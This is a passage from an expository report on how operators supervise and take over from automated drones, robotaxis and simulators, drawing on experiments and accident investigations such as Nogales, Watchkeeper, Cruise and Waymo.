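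### Four hours with little to do

Mary Cummings and colleagues tested the effect of boredom in an experiment published in 2013. Thirty people each spent four hours supervising a simulated group of uncrewed vehicles that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the session.

Distraction didn't always lead to a poor result. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. This person returned to the task often enough to help the software when necessary. A long mission can therefore still succeed despite the half-hour limit on vigilance, as long as its tasks can wait until the operator next checks the display. Checking every few minutes would not help a supervisor whose drone is six seconds from a wire.

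### Experiments on taking back control

Attention is only part of the problem, so researchers also study "return to manual", when the operator resumes a task after its automation fails or hands it back. They typically let people work with automation for a while, make it fail, and measure how well people do the task without it.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used a navigation task to test how well people take over when automation fails. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, helped people decide what to do. The study compared five levels of control: no help, advice, action with the person's consent, action unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide. They also had lower situation awareness, and their understanding had suffered more than their perception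 of the basic facts. Workload didn't differ significantly between the levels, so having less work cannot easily explain the loss. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Intermediate levels, which kept people partly involved, seemed to protect their awareness.

Four years later, Endsley and David Kaber divided a more dynamic task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed it with different divisions of work between person and computer. Automating the last step helped most while everything worked. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Awareness was higher when the computer selected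 the option, which does not fit well with the idea that making decisions keeps people aware. People may have more attention for following events when the computer makes the choice.

In 2000 Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley applied similar levels of automation to a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person operates from a distance. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to operating a remote vehicle. As expected, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced operators' awareness and made them worse at returning to manual control.

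### Eighteen experiments combined

These three experiments are among the 18 that Wickens and colleagues combined in 2014. They use the term "lumberjack effect", from the idea that a taller tree falls harder, for the expected trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and then by results, treating two systems as tied if the difference in their results was not statistically significant. A rank correlation compares the two rankings. It is +1 if the measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. A positive figure is good for performance and awareness, but for workload it means more work.

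| | Routine performance | Return to manual | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with an expert system, 1995 | no figure | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Dynamic control task, 1999 | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| Telerobot, 2000 | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Average of all experiments with data | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Number of experiments with data | 16 | 9 | 12 | 11 |

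The benefit of autonomy in routine work is clear (p < 0.001), but the evidence that it harms awareness and the return to manual control is weaker. For return to manual control, five of the nine correlations are negative, three are at or near zero and one is positive. An average this far below zero would occur by chance with probability 0.031, and the figure for awareness is 0.049. Both come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Such tests are defensible here because the prediction came first, but two-sided tests would double the probabilities to about 0.06 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

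The correlations also don't measure the size of an effect. If an experiment compares only two systems, any significant difference between them gives a correlation of +1 or −1, whether the more automated system doubles the recovery time or increases it by a tenth. So the average of −0.34 shows that return to manual tends to get worse with more automation, but not by how much.

### Is there a safe boundary?

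The combined analysis also proposed that the danger rises sharply when automation goes from gathering and analysing information to selecting the action. The operator may then stop doing the mental work that kept them ready to take over. People remember something better if they produce it themselves than if they only read it, and choosing actions may help operators in a similar way. For the pipeline drone, this would favour software that marks the wire and the dark patch but leaves the operator to choose the detour.

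Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on opposite sides of this boundary. In these six, the correlation with routine performance rose from +0.51 to +0.68, and the correlation with return to manual went from −0.34 to −0.90.

The second figure rests on only two of the six experiments. The other four, including the MIT experiment with four drones, have no return-to-manual result in the table of individual studies. The two experiments found correlations of −0.82 and −1, which average about −0.9. Both came from the same three researchers in Berlin, two of whom also worked on the combined analysis, and both used a simulated process-control task. One experiment tested people by day and again at night after they had been awake for a long time. Without these two experiments, the average correlation for return to manual weakens from −0.34 to −0.17 across the remaining seven.

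The experiment with a correlation of −0.82 is the first of two in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper, and it doesn't clearly support a boundary at that point. Fifty-six engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, in which any of nine faults could occur. After choosing a repair, they had to control the affected part by hand for 60 seconds while the repair took place. Some had no help, and the others used one of three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the right actions, and the third also carried them out if the participant agreed.

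Manzey and colleagues report that problems with returning to manual control appeared with the most automated aid, the one that carried out the actions. If the proposed boundary were right, these problems should already have appeared with the second aid. Their finding fits the 1999 experiment, in which people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions. The critical step may therefore be letting the automation carry out actions as well as select them. An operator who approves every detour but leaves the flying to the autopilot could stay good at judging detours while becoming worse at flying them.

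In an earlier experiment with a similar life-support task, Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. When the automation failed completely, people who had used the more automated aid did better. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because the veto gave them a fixed period in which to do so. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong effects of practice make the result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that people can stay ready to take over from a more automated system if they use their free time to follow what it is doing.

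### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of these experiments used students, who had little skill to lose, and lasted only about an hour. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the prediction with licensed nuclear crews. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and neither their workload nor their performance after a failure changed as predicted.

Eight crews of three people each went through four scenarios, with a different degree of automation in the software that guided them through a procedure. During the first half hour, the crew tested the valves that relieve pressure in the plant, and one stuck open. They could isolate it by closing a block valve in the same line. Later, a separate fault and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the pressure relief system into use again. The crew had to remember the stuck valve and close the block valve quickly to stop the plant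 losing coolant.

Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve had failed, not the automation, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the second objection by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting a meaningful effect, but they still found no significant difference in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The small sample is therefore a less convincing explanation, but the objection about the valve remains.

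Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 and disagreed with both sides. Unlike Wickens and colleagues, Endsley accepted the stuck valve as representative of many automation failures, but argued that it could hardly surprise a crew after the first scenario because the same kind of fault occurred in every one. Endsley also criticised the awareness measure because crews rated the importance of eight readings only after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that crews had not simply learned the answer, since some never thought of using the block valve and others thought of it late. They added that nobody has yet adequately validated any measure of situation awareness for process control.

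The two sides also understand the prediction differently. For Endsley, more automation makes it more likely that an operator will be out of the loop, but competing tasks, training and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing also affect that probability. In her view, one experiment that doesn't find the effect therefore proves little. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the original model predicts harm from the degree of automation alone, so its defenders should either demonstrate the effect in realistic work or change the model. Endsley's version is more plausible, but it is less useful to a designer who knows only the degree of automation and would also need to know how much each of the other conditions matters. The nuclear experiment was not designed to measure that.

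### Different kinds of failure

The argument about the valve led Jamieson and Skraaning to ask what counts as an automation failure. In 2024 they proposed classifying failures caused by automation into three groups, and 15 commentaries by other researchers accompanied the proposal. An *elementary* failure is a breakdown in the automation itself, as when the pipeline drone's wire-avoidance software crashes. In a *systemic* failure, parts that depend on each other go wrong together. For example, the software might run as designed while a dirty laser scanner fails to detect a wire. A *breakdown in interaction* happens when the design misleads the operator, for example if the drone changes mode without showing it on the display.

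These failures probably make different demands on a supervisor. If the software crashes, an alarm can sound, and the supervisor mainly needs flying skill. But every indicator may look normal when the scanner is dirty, so the supervisor has to doubt a system that has been reliable for months. Endsley objected that there was no evidence people respond differently to the various kinds of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that this evidence was missing and said they had begun experiments on systemic failures.

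Existing experiments cover only part of this range. Kanaan and Donmez used the classification to sort 93 cases from research on automated driving. The car entered an unexpected or hidden mode in 82 of them, and only two were systemic failures.

The timing of failures in experiments is also unrealistic, according to the psychologist Shayne Loft. Most experiments make failures occur at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. Operators in aviation and defence learn which conditions cause trouble, so they can better predict when they will have to step in. Experiments may therefore exaggerate the problem for experienced operators. They may also understate it, because most include several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure and then get better at noticing later ones, but in service a supervisor may have worked for a year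 before the first failure.

A graduate student tested the lumberjack effect in 2022 with simulated uncrewed aircraft. Every participant worked at low, medium and high degrees of automation, but the automation was reliable for one group and failed for the other. If the effect is real, extra automation should help the first group more than the second, and may even harm the second. Performance depended on both the degree of automation and its reliability, but the effect of extra automation did not differ significantly between the groups. This is only modest evidence against the lumberjack effect, because detecting a difference between two effects takes many more participants than detecting either effect alone.

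### Operators at the far end of a data link

None of the experiments described here compared remote operators with onboard operators doing the same job, so the effect of distance has to be inferred. The clearest difference is that remote operators have fewer cues that might alert them to a mistake. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots often followed it even though they could feel that the aircraft was behaving differently. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. Remote pilots would not feel the aircraft, so they would have one less chance to notice the error. But since pilots who had this cue often failed to use it, giving remote operators artificial motion cues might not help much.

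Distance also makes it harder for a driver who has stopped paying attention to work out what is happening around the vehicle. A driver on board can look around, while a remote driver must rely on camera views that may lack depth and fine detail. Suppose a remote driver needs eight seconds to do this. At 50 km/h, the car travels 111 metres in that time, compared with about 4 metres during a signal delay of 300 milliseconds. Reducing the delay would therefore do little to shorten the first part of a takeover. The delay matters more once the driver starts to steer, because an unpractised driver is more likely to overcorrect, and delay makes overcorrection more dangerous.

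Remote operators who rarely drive may never become practised. Vay's drivers needed about 400 kilometres of remote driving before their average speed levelled off. Suppose an operator supervises cars that together cover 100 kilometres a day, and steers for 1% of that distance. The operator gets one kilometre of practice a day and would need more than a year to reach 400. With more reliable cars, it would take even longer. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because people rarely have to intervene.

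The results from the nuclear simulator probably apply best to remote operators working in similar conditions. The simulator crews had three members, professional training and written procedures, and they kept working through the procedure even when the software did much of it. The crew of a large military drone may have comparable support. One person looking after 20 delivery robots has much less support and has to divide their awareness among all 20.

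A slow takeover does less harm if the vehicle can safely wait for the operator. Bainbridge thought manual intervention was workable if the operator could leave the process for several minutes while finding out what was happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By the same reasoning, an operator's readiness matters most when the vehicle can't wait, as with a car in fast traffic that can't stop itself safely.

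One possible advantage of remote operation is that operators usually sit at a desk, where sensors could monitor them. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested whether such sensors can detect lost awareness. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) Thirty-one people ran a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes, managing its fuel, radio and warning lights and taking the controls when the autopilot failed. The researchers stopped the simulation 12 times, blanked the screen and asked 18 questions about what was happening and what would happen next. They tried to predict the scores from signals such as brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and breathing.

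On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average score, the sensors scored 0.36 for awareness as a whole, 0.26 for predicting what would come next, 0.14 for perceiving the basic facts and 0.00 for understanding what those facts meant. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use sensors to decide whether an operator is ready to take over, because understanding suffered most in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris. An operator could look at the right part of the screen and still not understand what the vehicle is doing.

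## What do accidents and field records show?

In most experiments on taking back control, the automation just stops. Real accidents can start with a less clear-cut problem, such as a frozen screen or a bank of fog, and get worse when the operator responds. Official investigations describe some of these cases in enough detail to show what the automation did, what the operator saw and which design choice mattered.

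### A lever with two jobs

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B was patrolling near Nogales, Arizona, for US Customs and Border Protection. The autopilot was holding the aircraft's altitude, airspeed and heading. The pilot sat at one of two nearly identical consoles in a ground station, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other.

Each console had a "condition lever". On the console in control of the aircraft, the forward position kept the engine's fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stayed in the middle. Anyone who transferred control to the second console without first pushing its lever forward would shut off the engine.

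The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Brief of Accident* (2007) records how this happened. The pilot's screen froze, and the pilot hurriedly switched consoles without using the checklist, which requires matching the levers first. An engine warning appeared four seconds later, but the pilot noticed only that the aircraft was losing height. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't use it. An alarm sounded, but its tone was the same for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot decided that the second console had frozen too.

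The pilot then relied on the automation. If the aircraft lost its link, it would climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until somebody regained contact. About two minutes after the switch, the technician deliberately cut the link to trigger this response. But the aircraft could not climb without its engine. It glided down along the course, sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and hit a desert slope within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was injured.

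Other automatic functions failed because they depended on each other. The engine could normally restart itself, but only with the lever in the running position. The automatic ignition also needed the satellite link, which the aircraft had switched off to save its battery. The aircraft had switched off its transponder for the same reason, so air traffic controllers could no longer see its altitude.

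An instructor came over from a nearby hangar and saw that the levers on the console were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft was out of reach. The pilot had flown for 3,571 hours, but only 27 of them were on the Predator B. Another 519 were on the earlier Predator A, which has no such lever that pilots need to match. Customs and Border Protection had allowed this pilot to fly only with an instructor in the ground station.

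The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It also listed the repeated console freezes as a factor, and a log recorded 16 since the previous December. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) focuses more on the design. It recommends changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, and warnings that show the most urgent fault first. It also describes an incident in July 2004, when a Coast Guard crew cut the fuel to a very similar aircraft while switching positions but managed to restart the engine.

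One proposed remedy was to block the transfer of control whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would have prevented the accident without changing the aircraft's place on any scale of autonomy. The pilot's mistaken belief that the second console had frozen also mattered, because the NTSB concluded that a quick diagnosis should have allowed a restart.

A frozen workstation also preceded the loss of a Global Hawk in North Dakota on 6 August 2021, but this time the pilot left the link on. Marchbank recounts in *The unseen hand* that the aircraft was programmed to return to base by itself after this failure. Because the pilot had not cut the link, the aircraft stayed too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground north of the base. The Air Force's investigation found that it would have descended on a normal approach if the link had been cut. In Arizona,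 cutting the link had contributed to the loss, so a general rule such as "if in doubt, let the automation take over" would not have saved both aircraft. The pilots needed to know what the automation would do in the aircraft's actual condition.

### Watchkeeper's false landings

The crew of a Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone weighing up to 500 kilograms, can order a landing or abort one, but an onboard computer moves the control surfaces. To land, the computer must detect when the wheels have touched the ground. An earlier drone used a switch on the landing gear, but some switches had failed and rough airstrips could damage them. Thales, the main contractor, chose software instead. When laser altimeters read less than one metre, the software starts checking for the jolt of the main wheels and the nose-down rotation that follows.

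On 2 November 2015 a Watchkeeper returned to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, in fog and low cloud. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs its three attempts to land. Each time, cloud just below the aircraft reflected light from the laser altimeters, so they read less than a metre when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up.

| Attempt | Laser readings | What the software registered | Result |
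|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | Ground close, but no touchdown before the time limit | Automatic abort |
| Second | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | A touchdown, then a bounce | Automatic abort |
| Third | 0.34 m and 0.94 m | A touchdown, a bounce, then an aircraft on the ground | Crew had disabled the abort, so the approach continued |

The false touchdowns occurred when the aircraft dipped its nose to join the glide path and the software registered this as the nose wheel coming down. After each abort the crew saw the message "land status timeout", with no mention of the lasers or the cloud. On the second attempt the display also briefly showed "air jump", the software's term for a bounce. Someone who knew the landing logic well would have recognized the fault from a bounce at 300 feet.

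Instead the crew selected "master override", which disables every automatic abort. On the third attempt, the software registered the aircraft as on the ground at 325 feet and kept that status for the remaining minute of an otherwise normal descent. At 23 feet it began its post-landing routine, which includes pushing the nose down so that the front wheel can steer. The aircraft hit the runway at a 35-degree angle.

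The inquiry identified three direct causes: the cloud, the software's use of laser readings at that height, and the flawed landing logic. The manufacturer gave the lasers' effective range as 50 metres, but the software began using them at about 110. The computer also had height readings from GPS and air pressure. Comparing the laser readings with either would have exposed the error, but the computer didn't do this at that stage.

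The design of the overrides made matters worse. Crews could override many of the abort conditions one at a time, but they could disable the time limit that had stopped the first two attempts only by disabling all the others too. The crew could either leave the time limit on and have the computer keep aborting the landing, or disable every abort condition and have it land whatever happened.

The crew could also have waited. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. But darkness was 90 minutes away, the captain felt pressure to land, and the written procedures made landing in low cloud seem routine. Thales restricted its own test flights when there was cloud at the start of the approach, but had not told the Army about this restriction. The captain also had only 92 hours of live flying on the Watchkeeper, and the pilot had 48.

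With cloud below 100 feet and visibility of 200 metres, a pilot using a camera would have seen the runway only in the last few seconds, if at all, so this is not a case for landing by hand. A better design would have kept the automatic landing but checked the lasers against another source of height and shown the crew why the system had aborted.

The Army had already lost a Watchkeeper to the same landing logic in October 2014. According to FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*, the crew worried that a wet runway would confuse the lasers and trigger an abort, so they selected master override. Turbulence then triggered a false touchdown reading. Investigators warned about the software, but the project team thought a repeat of that weather unlikely and left the software unchanged. Different weather caused the second crash. The team's reasoning was weak because the fault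 remained and nobody knew how many other conditions could trigger it.

The opposite error contributed to a crash in June 2018. Forces News reports that a Watchkeeper touched down beyond its planned point, but the computer failed to register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the drone aborted the landing, powered up its engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school. Since it was already climbing, it might have gone round for another attempt if the pilot had not cut the engine. By then the Army had lost five of its 54 Watchkeepers in crashes.

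The other two losses came in early 2017. Janes reports that Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". Felton also thought the system was too complex for the people who flew it. Supervisors are unlikely to be able to predict what software will do if its maker doesn't fully understand it.

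### Counting human error

Researchers have sorted large numbers of military accidents by cause to learn how common each kind is, which investigations of single accidents can't show. Their results differ widely. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) compares several. A 2003 US Defense Department study found human error in 17% of accidents with uncrewed aircraft, while other studies put the figure between 34% and 51%. The highest overall figure, 60.2%, came from a US Air Force study by Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues, published in a journal in 2006. It found human factors in 133 of 221 accidents across the armed forces from 1994 to 2003.

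These studies did not all count the same thing. Tvaryanas and colleagues used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers supervision, training and management as well as the operator's actions. The pilot may have done nothing wrong in some of the 133 accidents, so the share that operators caused may be lower than 60.2%.

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) sorts Army, Navy and Air Force accidents into human factors, maintenance, aircraft and unknown causes, and allows one accident to fall into several categories. The Nogales crash would belong in at least two, because the console froze and the pilot skipped the checklist. If only one cause were allowed, two analysts might reasonably choose different ones.

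In a conference paper with the same title, Williams (2005) found that human factors accounted for between 21% and 68% of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft, and that electrical or mechanical failure was the larger cause for most types. Williams also concluded that people could have predicted many of the accidents by studying the controls and procedures. Nogales is an example, since anyone who compared the two uses of the lever could have foreseen the shutdown.

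A high share of accidents from human error doesn't necessarily mean that operators perform badly. Suppose a type of aircraft has 100 accidents, 60 from mechanical failure and 40 from human error. If better engines prevent 40 of the mechanical ones, the share from human error rises from 40% to 67%, even though operators make no more mistakes than before.

People may have become more prone to error with the US Army's Shadow, a small surveillance drone. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, up from 17% in the previous three years. Flight hours fell, and the rate of less severe mishaps nearly doubled. If that increase covers the same periods and mishaps, the rate of human-error mishaps rose more than fourfold (0.40 × 1.9 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 4.5). Lack of practice is a plausible explanation, but changes in crews, missions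 or the way investigators assign causes could also account for the rise.

In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) examined 95 Predator accidents and safety incidents from 1997 to 2005 to see whether the same combinations of failures kept recurring. Designers can do more with a recurring sequence, such as a frozen screen followed by a rushed transfer of control, than with a percentage for human error.

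Accident records also leave out most of the occasions when an operator prevented a crash. The Coast Guard crew made much the same slip as the pilot at Nogales, but their quick restart prevented an accident. If a more automated aircraft has fewer accidents caused by operators, part of the reason may be that its operators have less to do. To judge whether removing the operator would improve safety, we would also need to know how many accidents operators prevent, and few records include that information.

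### Landing by hand or automatically

Landing offers the best chance to compare manual and automatic control, because the US armed forces have used both. On some older drones, an external pilot stood near the runway and steered by sight with a handset. Moving the stick right sent the drone to the pilot's right as it flew away, but to the pilot's left as it flew back to land. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) lists this reversal as one of three kinds of control problem behind accidents, along with transferring control between stations, as at Nogales, and the automation of flight control.

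Automatic landing removes the reversal because nobody has to steer. It also avoids the delay and narrow camera view that make landing from a ground station difficult. The Shadow lands automatically, which may help explain why some aircraft had a much lower share of human-factors accidents than others. But that share is unstable. In the Army's later figures, it more than doubled without a change from automatic to manual landing.

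For many years Air Force pilots landed the Predator and the larger Reaper by hand, using a camera in the nose, while the Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative from the same manufacturer, landed itself. People who favour automatic landing often cite this comparison, but a lower accident rate for the Gray Eagle would not be enough to show that automatic landing is safer, because the services differed in too many other ways. The Air Force used trained pilots, most of them officers, and often transferred control between a crew near the runway and another thousands of kilometres away. The Army mostly used enlisted soldiers, who stayed closer to the aircraft. The aircraft also differed in age, engine and backup systems.

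Air Force figures show how much these other differences can matter. In a tally made after 2011, the Predator had a lifetime rate of 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, while the Reaper had 4.58, about 40% lower. Pilots landed both by hand, so the landing method can't explain the gap. A gap of the same size between the Gray Eagle and the Predator would therefore be weak evidence that automatic landing reduces mishaps.

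Accident rates per flight hour are also a poor measure of landing safety, because an aircraft normally lands once per flight, however long the flight is. Suppose two types of drone each crash on one landing in 1,000. If the first flies for 20 hours at a time and the second for five, the first has five landing crashes per 100,000 flight hours and the second has 20. The second looks four times as dangerous, although its landings are equally safe. A fair comparison would count landing accidents per landing, in similar weather and with crews of similar experience.

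Accident records are also hard to interpret because US forces classify mishaps largely by the cost of the damage, so destroying a cheap drone may rank below damaging an expensive one. Comparisons with crewed aircraft need similar care. Aviation Today put the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft "several orders of magnitude" above that of crewed ones. A rate even two orders of magnitude below the Predator's lifetime rate would be one mishap per 1.3 million hours, which is closer to the record of airlines than to that of military aircraft.

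Automatic landing very probably reduces steering errors by tired or unpractised pilots. The Watchkeeper losses show that it can also introduce new errors, and that these may appear only in weather the designers did not test for. The records don't show which effect is larger across all aircraft.

### A robotaxi that moved after a collision

A robotaxi's software has to recognise what has just happened to the vehicle. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about six metres, causing serious injuries.

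Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and engineers from the consultancy Exponent examined the car's data. Their reports, published in January 2024, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car responded by pulling out of traffic, which is often sensible after a minor side impact. The Watchkeeper had also followed a procedure that suited a different situation.

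Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car began to pull over almost at once without requesting approval. They received a three-second video and then, within minutes, a 14-second one. Both showed that the car had hit somebody but ended before the dragging. The staff would have had a chance to do something useful if the car had stayed still after the impact and waited for help. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to such collisions.

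Early records of the crash were also misleading. Cruise left the dragging out of its first public account and its early reports to federal regulators, who later fined the company. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after the crash. An accident count based on the first reports would have listed a collision caused by a human driver, without showing that the automation made it worse.

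### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street, some at junctions, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Because so many signals were out at once, the requests formed a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

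The power cut is a real example of how a rush of requests can overwhelm a shared pool of operators. If only one crossing in 20 had led to a request, that would still have meant 350 requests on top of the usual ones. Asking for approval also isn't always the cautious choice. It was a safeguard at a single dark junction, but across a city it left cars standing in the road, where they could block buses and fire engines. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, which means they would rely less on operators when operators are scarce.

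### What crash rates leave out

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, according to the company, there were no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

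The same article gives the strongest evidence in Waymo's favour. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At an assumed human rate of four injury crashes per million miles, that would mean about 194 crashes instead of 1,080, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the result depends on how well the comparison matches the cars' roads and conditions, and on how many minor crashes human drivers fail to report. Waymo also has an interest in the outcome.

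This safety record is consistent with the freeway incidents. A count of injury crashes leaves out a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything, even though it may have endangered a worker there. It also leaves out a car that blocks a dark junction. Crash rates measure only one part of mission effectiveness, and regulators also have to consider rare mistakes that could have ended much worse.

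The comparison is between automated cars and human drivers on board, so it can't rank forms of remote control. It doesn't include cars that people steer remotely, so it can't show whether a remote driver would do better or worse than an automated car or a driver on board. Because it also doesn't include Waymo's cars without remote assistance, it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the software and how much from the people who assist it.

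Records of remote driving are still far too short to fill this gap. The Vay drivers whom Hans and colleagues studied in Las Vegas covered only about 15,000 miles. Ordinary drivers, at four injury crashes per million miles, would average 0.06 over that distance. If remote driving were ten times as dangerous, the expected number would be only 0.6, and the most likely result would still be no injury crashes. To expect ten injury crashes at the ordinary rate, a company would need 2.5 million miles of remote driving, more than 160 times the distance in the study.

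## Can the level of autonomy change during a mission?

Several of these crashes came shortly after a change of control. At Nogales the pilot moved to a second console, and a technician then cut the link so that the automation would take over. Two Watchkeeper crews switched off the automatic aborts before landing. Designers still build in changes of control because they want more automation when the operator is overloaded, and less when the operator has time to stay involved and in practice.

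In *adaptive automation* the system changes the level, and in *adaptable automation* the operator does. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation "triggered by conditions such as poor task performance and high operator workload". The pipeline drone's automation is adaptive if its software starts planning detours because the operator is overloaded, and adaptable if the operator presses a button to make it do so.

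An adaptive system can misjudge the operator's state, while an adaptable one relies on overloaded operators to notice that they need help and to use some of their remaining attention to ask for it.

### One adaptive cycle

An adaptive system changes the level of autonomy when a measurement crosses a threshold, and later changes it back. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, built a simple example for an experiment at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop computer: keeping a drifting circle on a target, responding to warning lights, tuning radios and balancing fuel tanks. The software tracked which jobs needed attention at each moment, and a model assigned a workload score to every combination. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the job whose automation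 would reduce the workload most. When the score fell below a lower threshold, it picked a job to return to the aviator.

On a real mission, the software would have to measure workload instead of reading it from a script. It could do this by tracking the operator's performance. In a NASA experiment by Montgomery, the computer could take over a monitoring task whenever the participant's performance fell below an acceptable standard. This method is direct, but the computer helps only after the person has started to make mistakes. The software could instead react to events, such as a second drone losing its link. Events are easy to detect, but they don't show whether a particular operator is struggling.

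Physiological signs, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, might reveal overload before performance drops. Vogl and colleagues used a model instead because these signals are noisy and differ from person to person, and they consider it infeasible at present to turn them into reliable decisions. In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies, Johnson (2025) found the largest benefits when the operator's state triggered the change. Changes triggered by events came next, and those triggered by performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Johnson gives no separate figures for the three triggers, so the size of the differences is unknown.

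The threshold for changing the level of autonomy is also hard to set. Researchers commonly say the level should change when workload is too high or too low, but *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* acknowledges that this is difficult to make concrete. Four drones may bore one operator and overwhelm another, and the same operator may cope less well at the end of a shift.

### How switching goes wrong

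A badly chosen pair of thresholds can make the system switch back and forth. Suppose the pipeline software takes over detour planning when the operator's workload exceeds 70 on a scale of 100, and hands it back when workload falls below 60. Planning contributes 20 points to the workload. A busy spell raises workload to 75, so the software takes over and workload drops to 55. Because 55 is below 60, the software hands planning back, workload returns to 75, and the cycle repeats.

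To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds must be larger than the drop in workload that the automation produces. With a lower threshold of 45, the operator gets planning back only when workload would still be below 65 afterwards. Designers can also make the software wait before each change, so that it doesn't react to a brief peak in workload, but then help may come too late.

Frequent changes also make it harder for operators to remember which tasks are theirs. Suppose the software gave wire avoidance back to the operator during a quiet spell two minutes ago. An operator who has forgotten this will watch the drone approach a wire and expect it to turn. Researchers call this a mode error. Operators have to learn a fixed division of work only once, but if it changes, they have to keep track of it for every vehicle. Johnson describes a study in which people distrusted automation that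 changed modes too often or without a clear reason, because they couldn't tell whether it was working properly.

A handover is often most likely at the worst time. A sudden storm may leave the planning software unable to find a safe detour while also causing problems with the operator's other drones. If the software hands over control at that point, the operator's workload jumps from 55 to 75, not including the effort of working out what the drone was doing.

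Even in a quiet period, the operator may not be ready to take over, because a supervisor with little to do may have stopped paying attention. The software can't judge readiness from recent performance on the task, since the operator hasn't been doing it. Physiological sensors can't yet provide this information either, as the experiment by Smith and colleagues showed.

### Which task to hand over, and for how long

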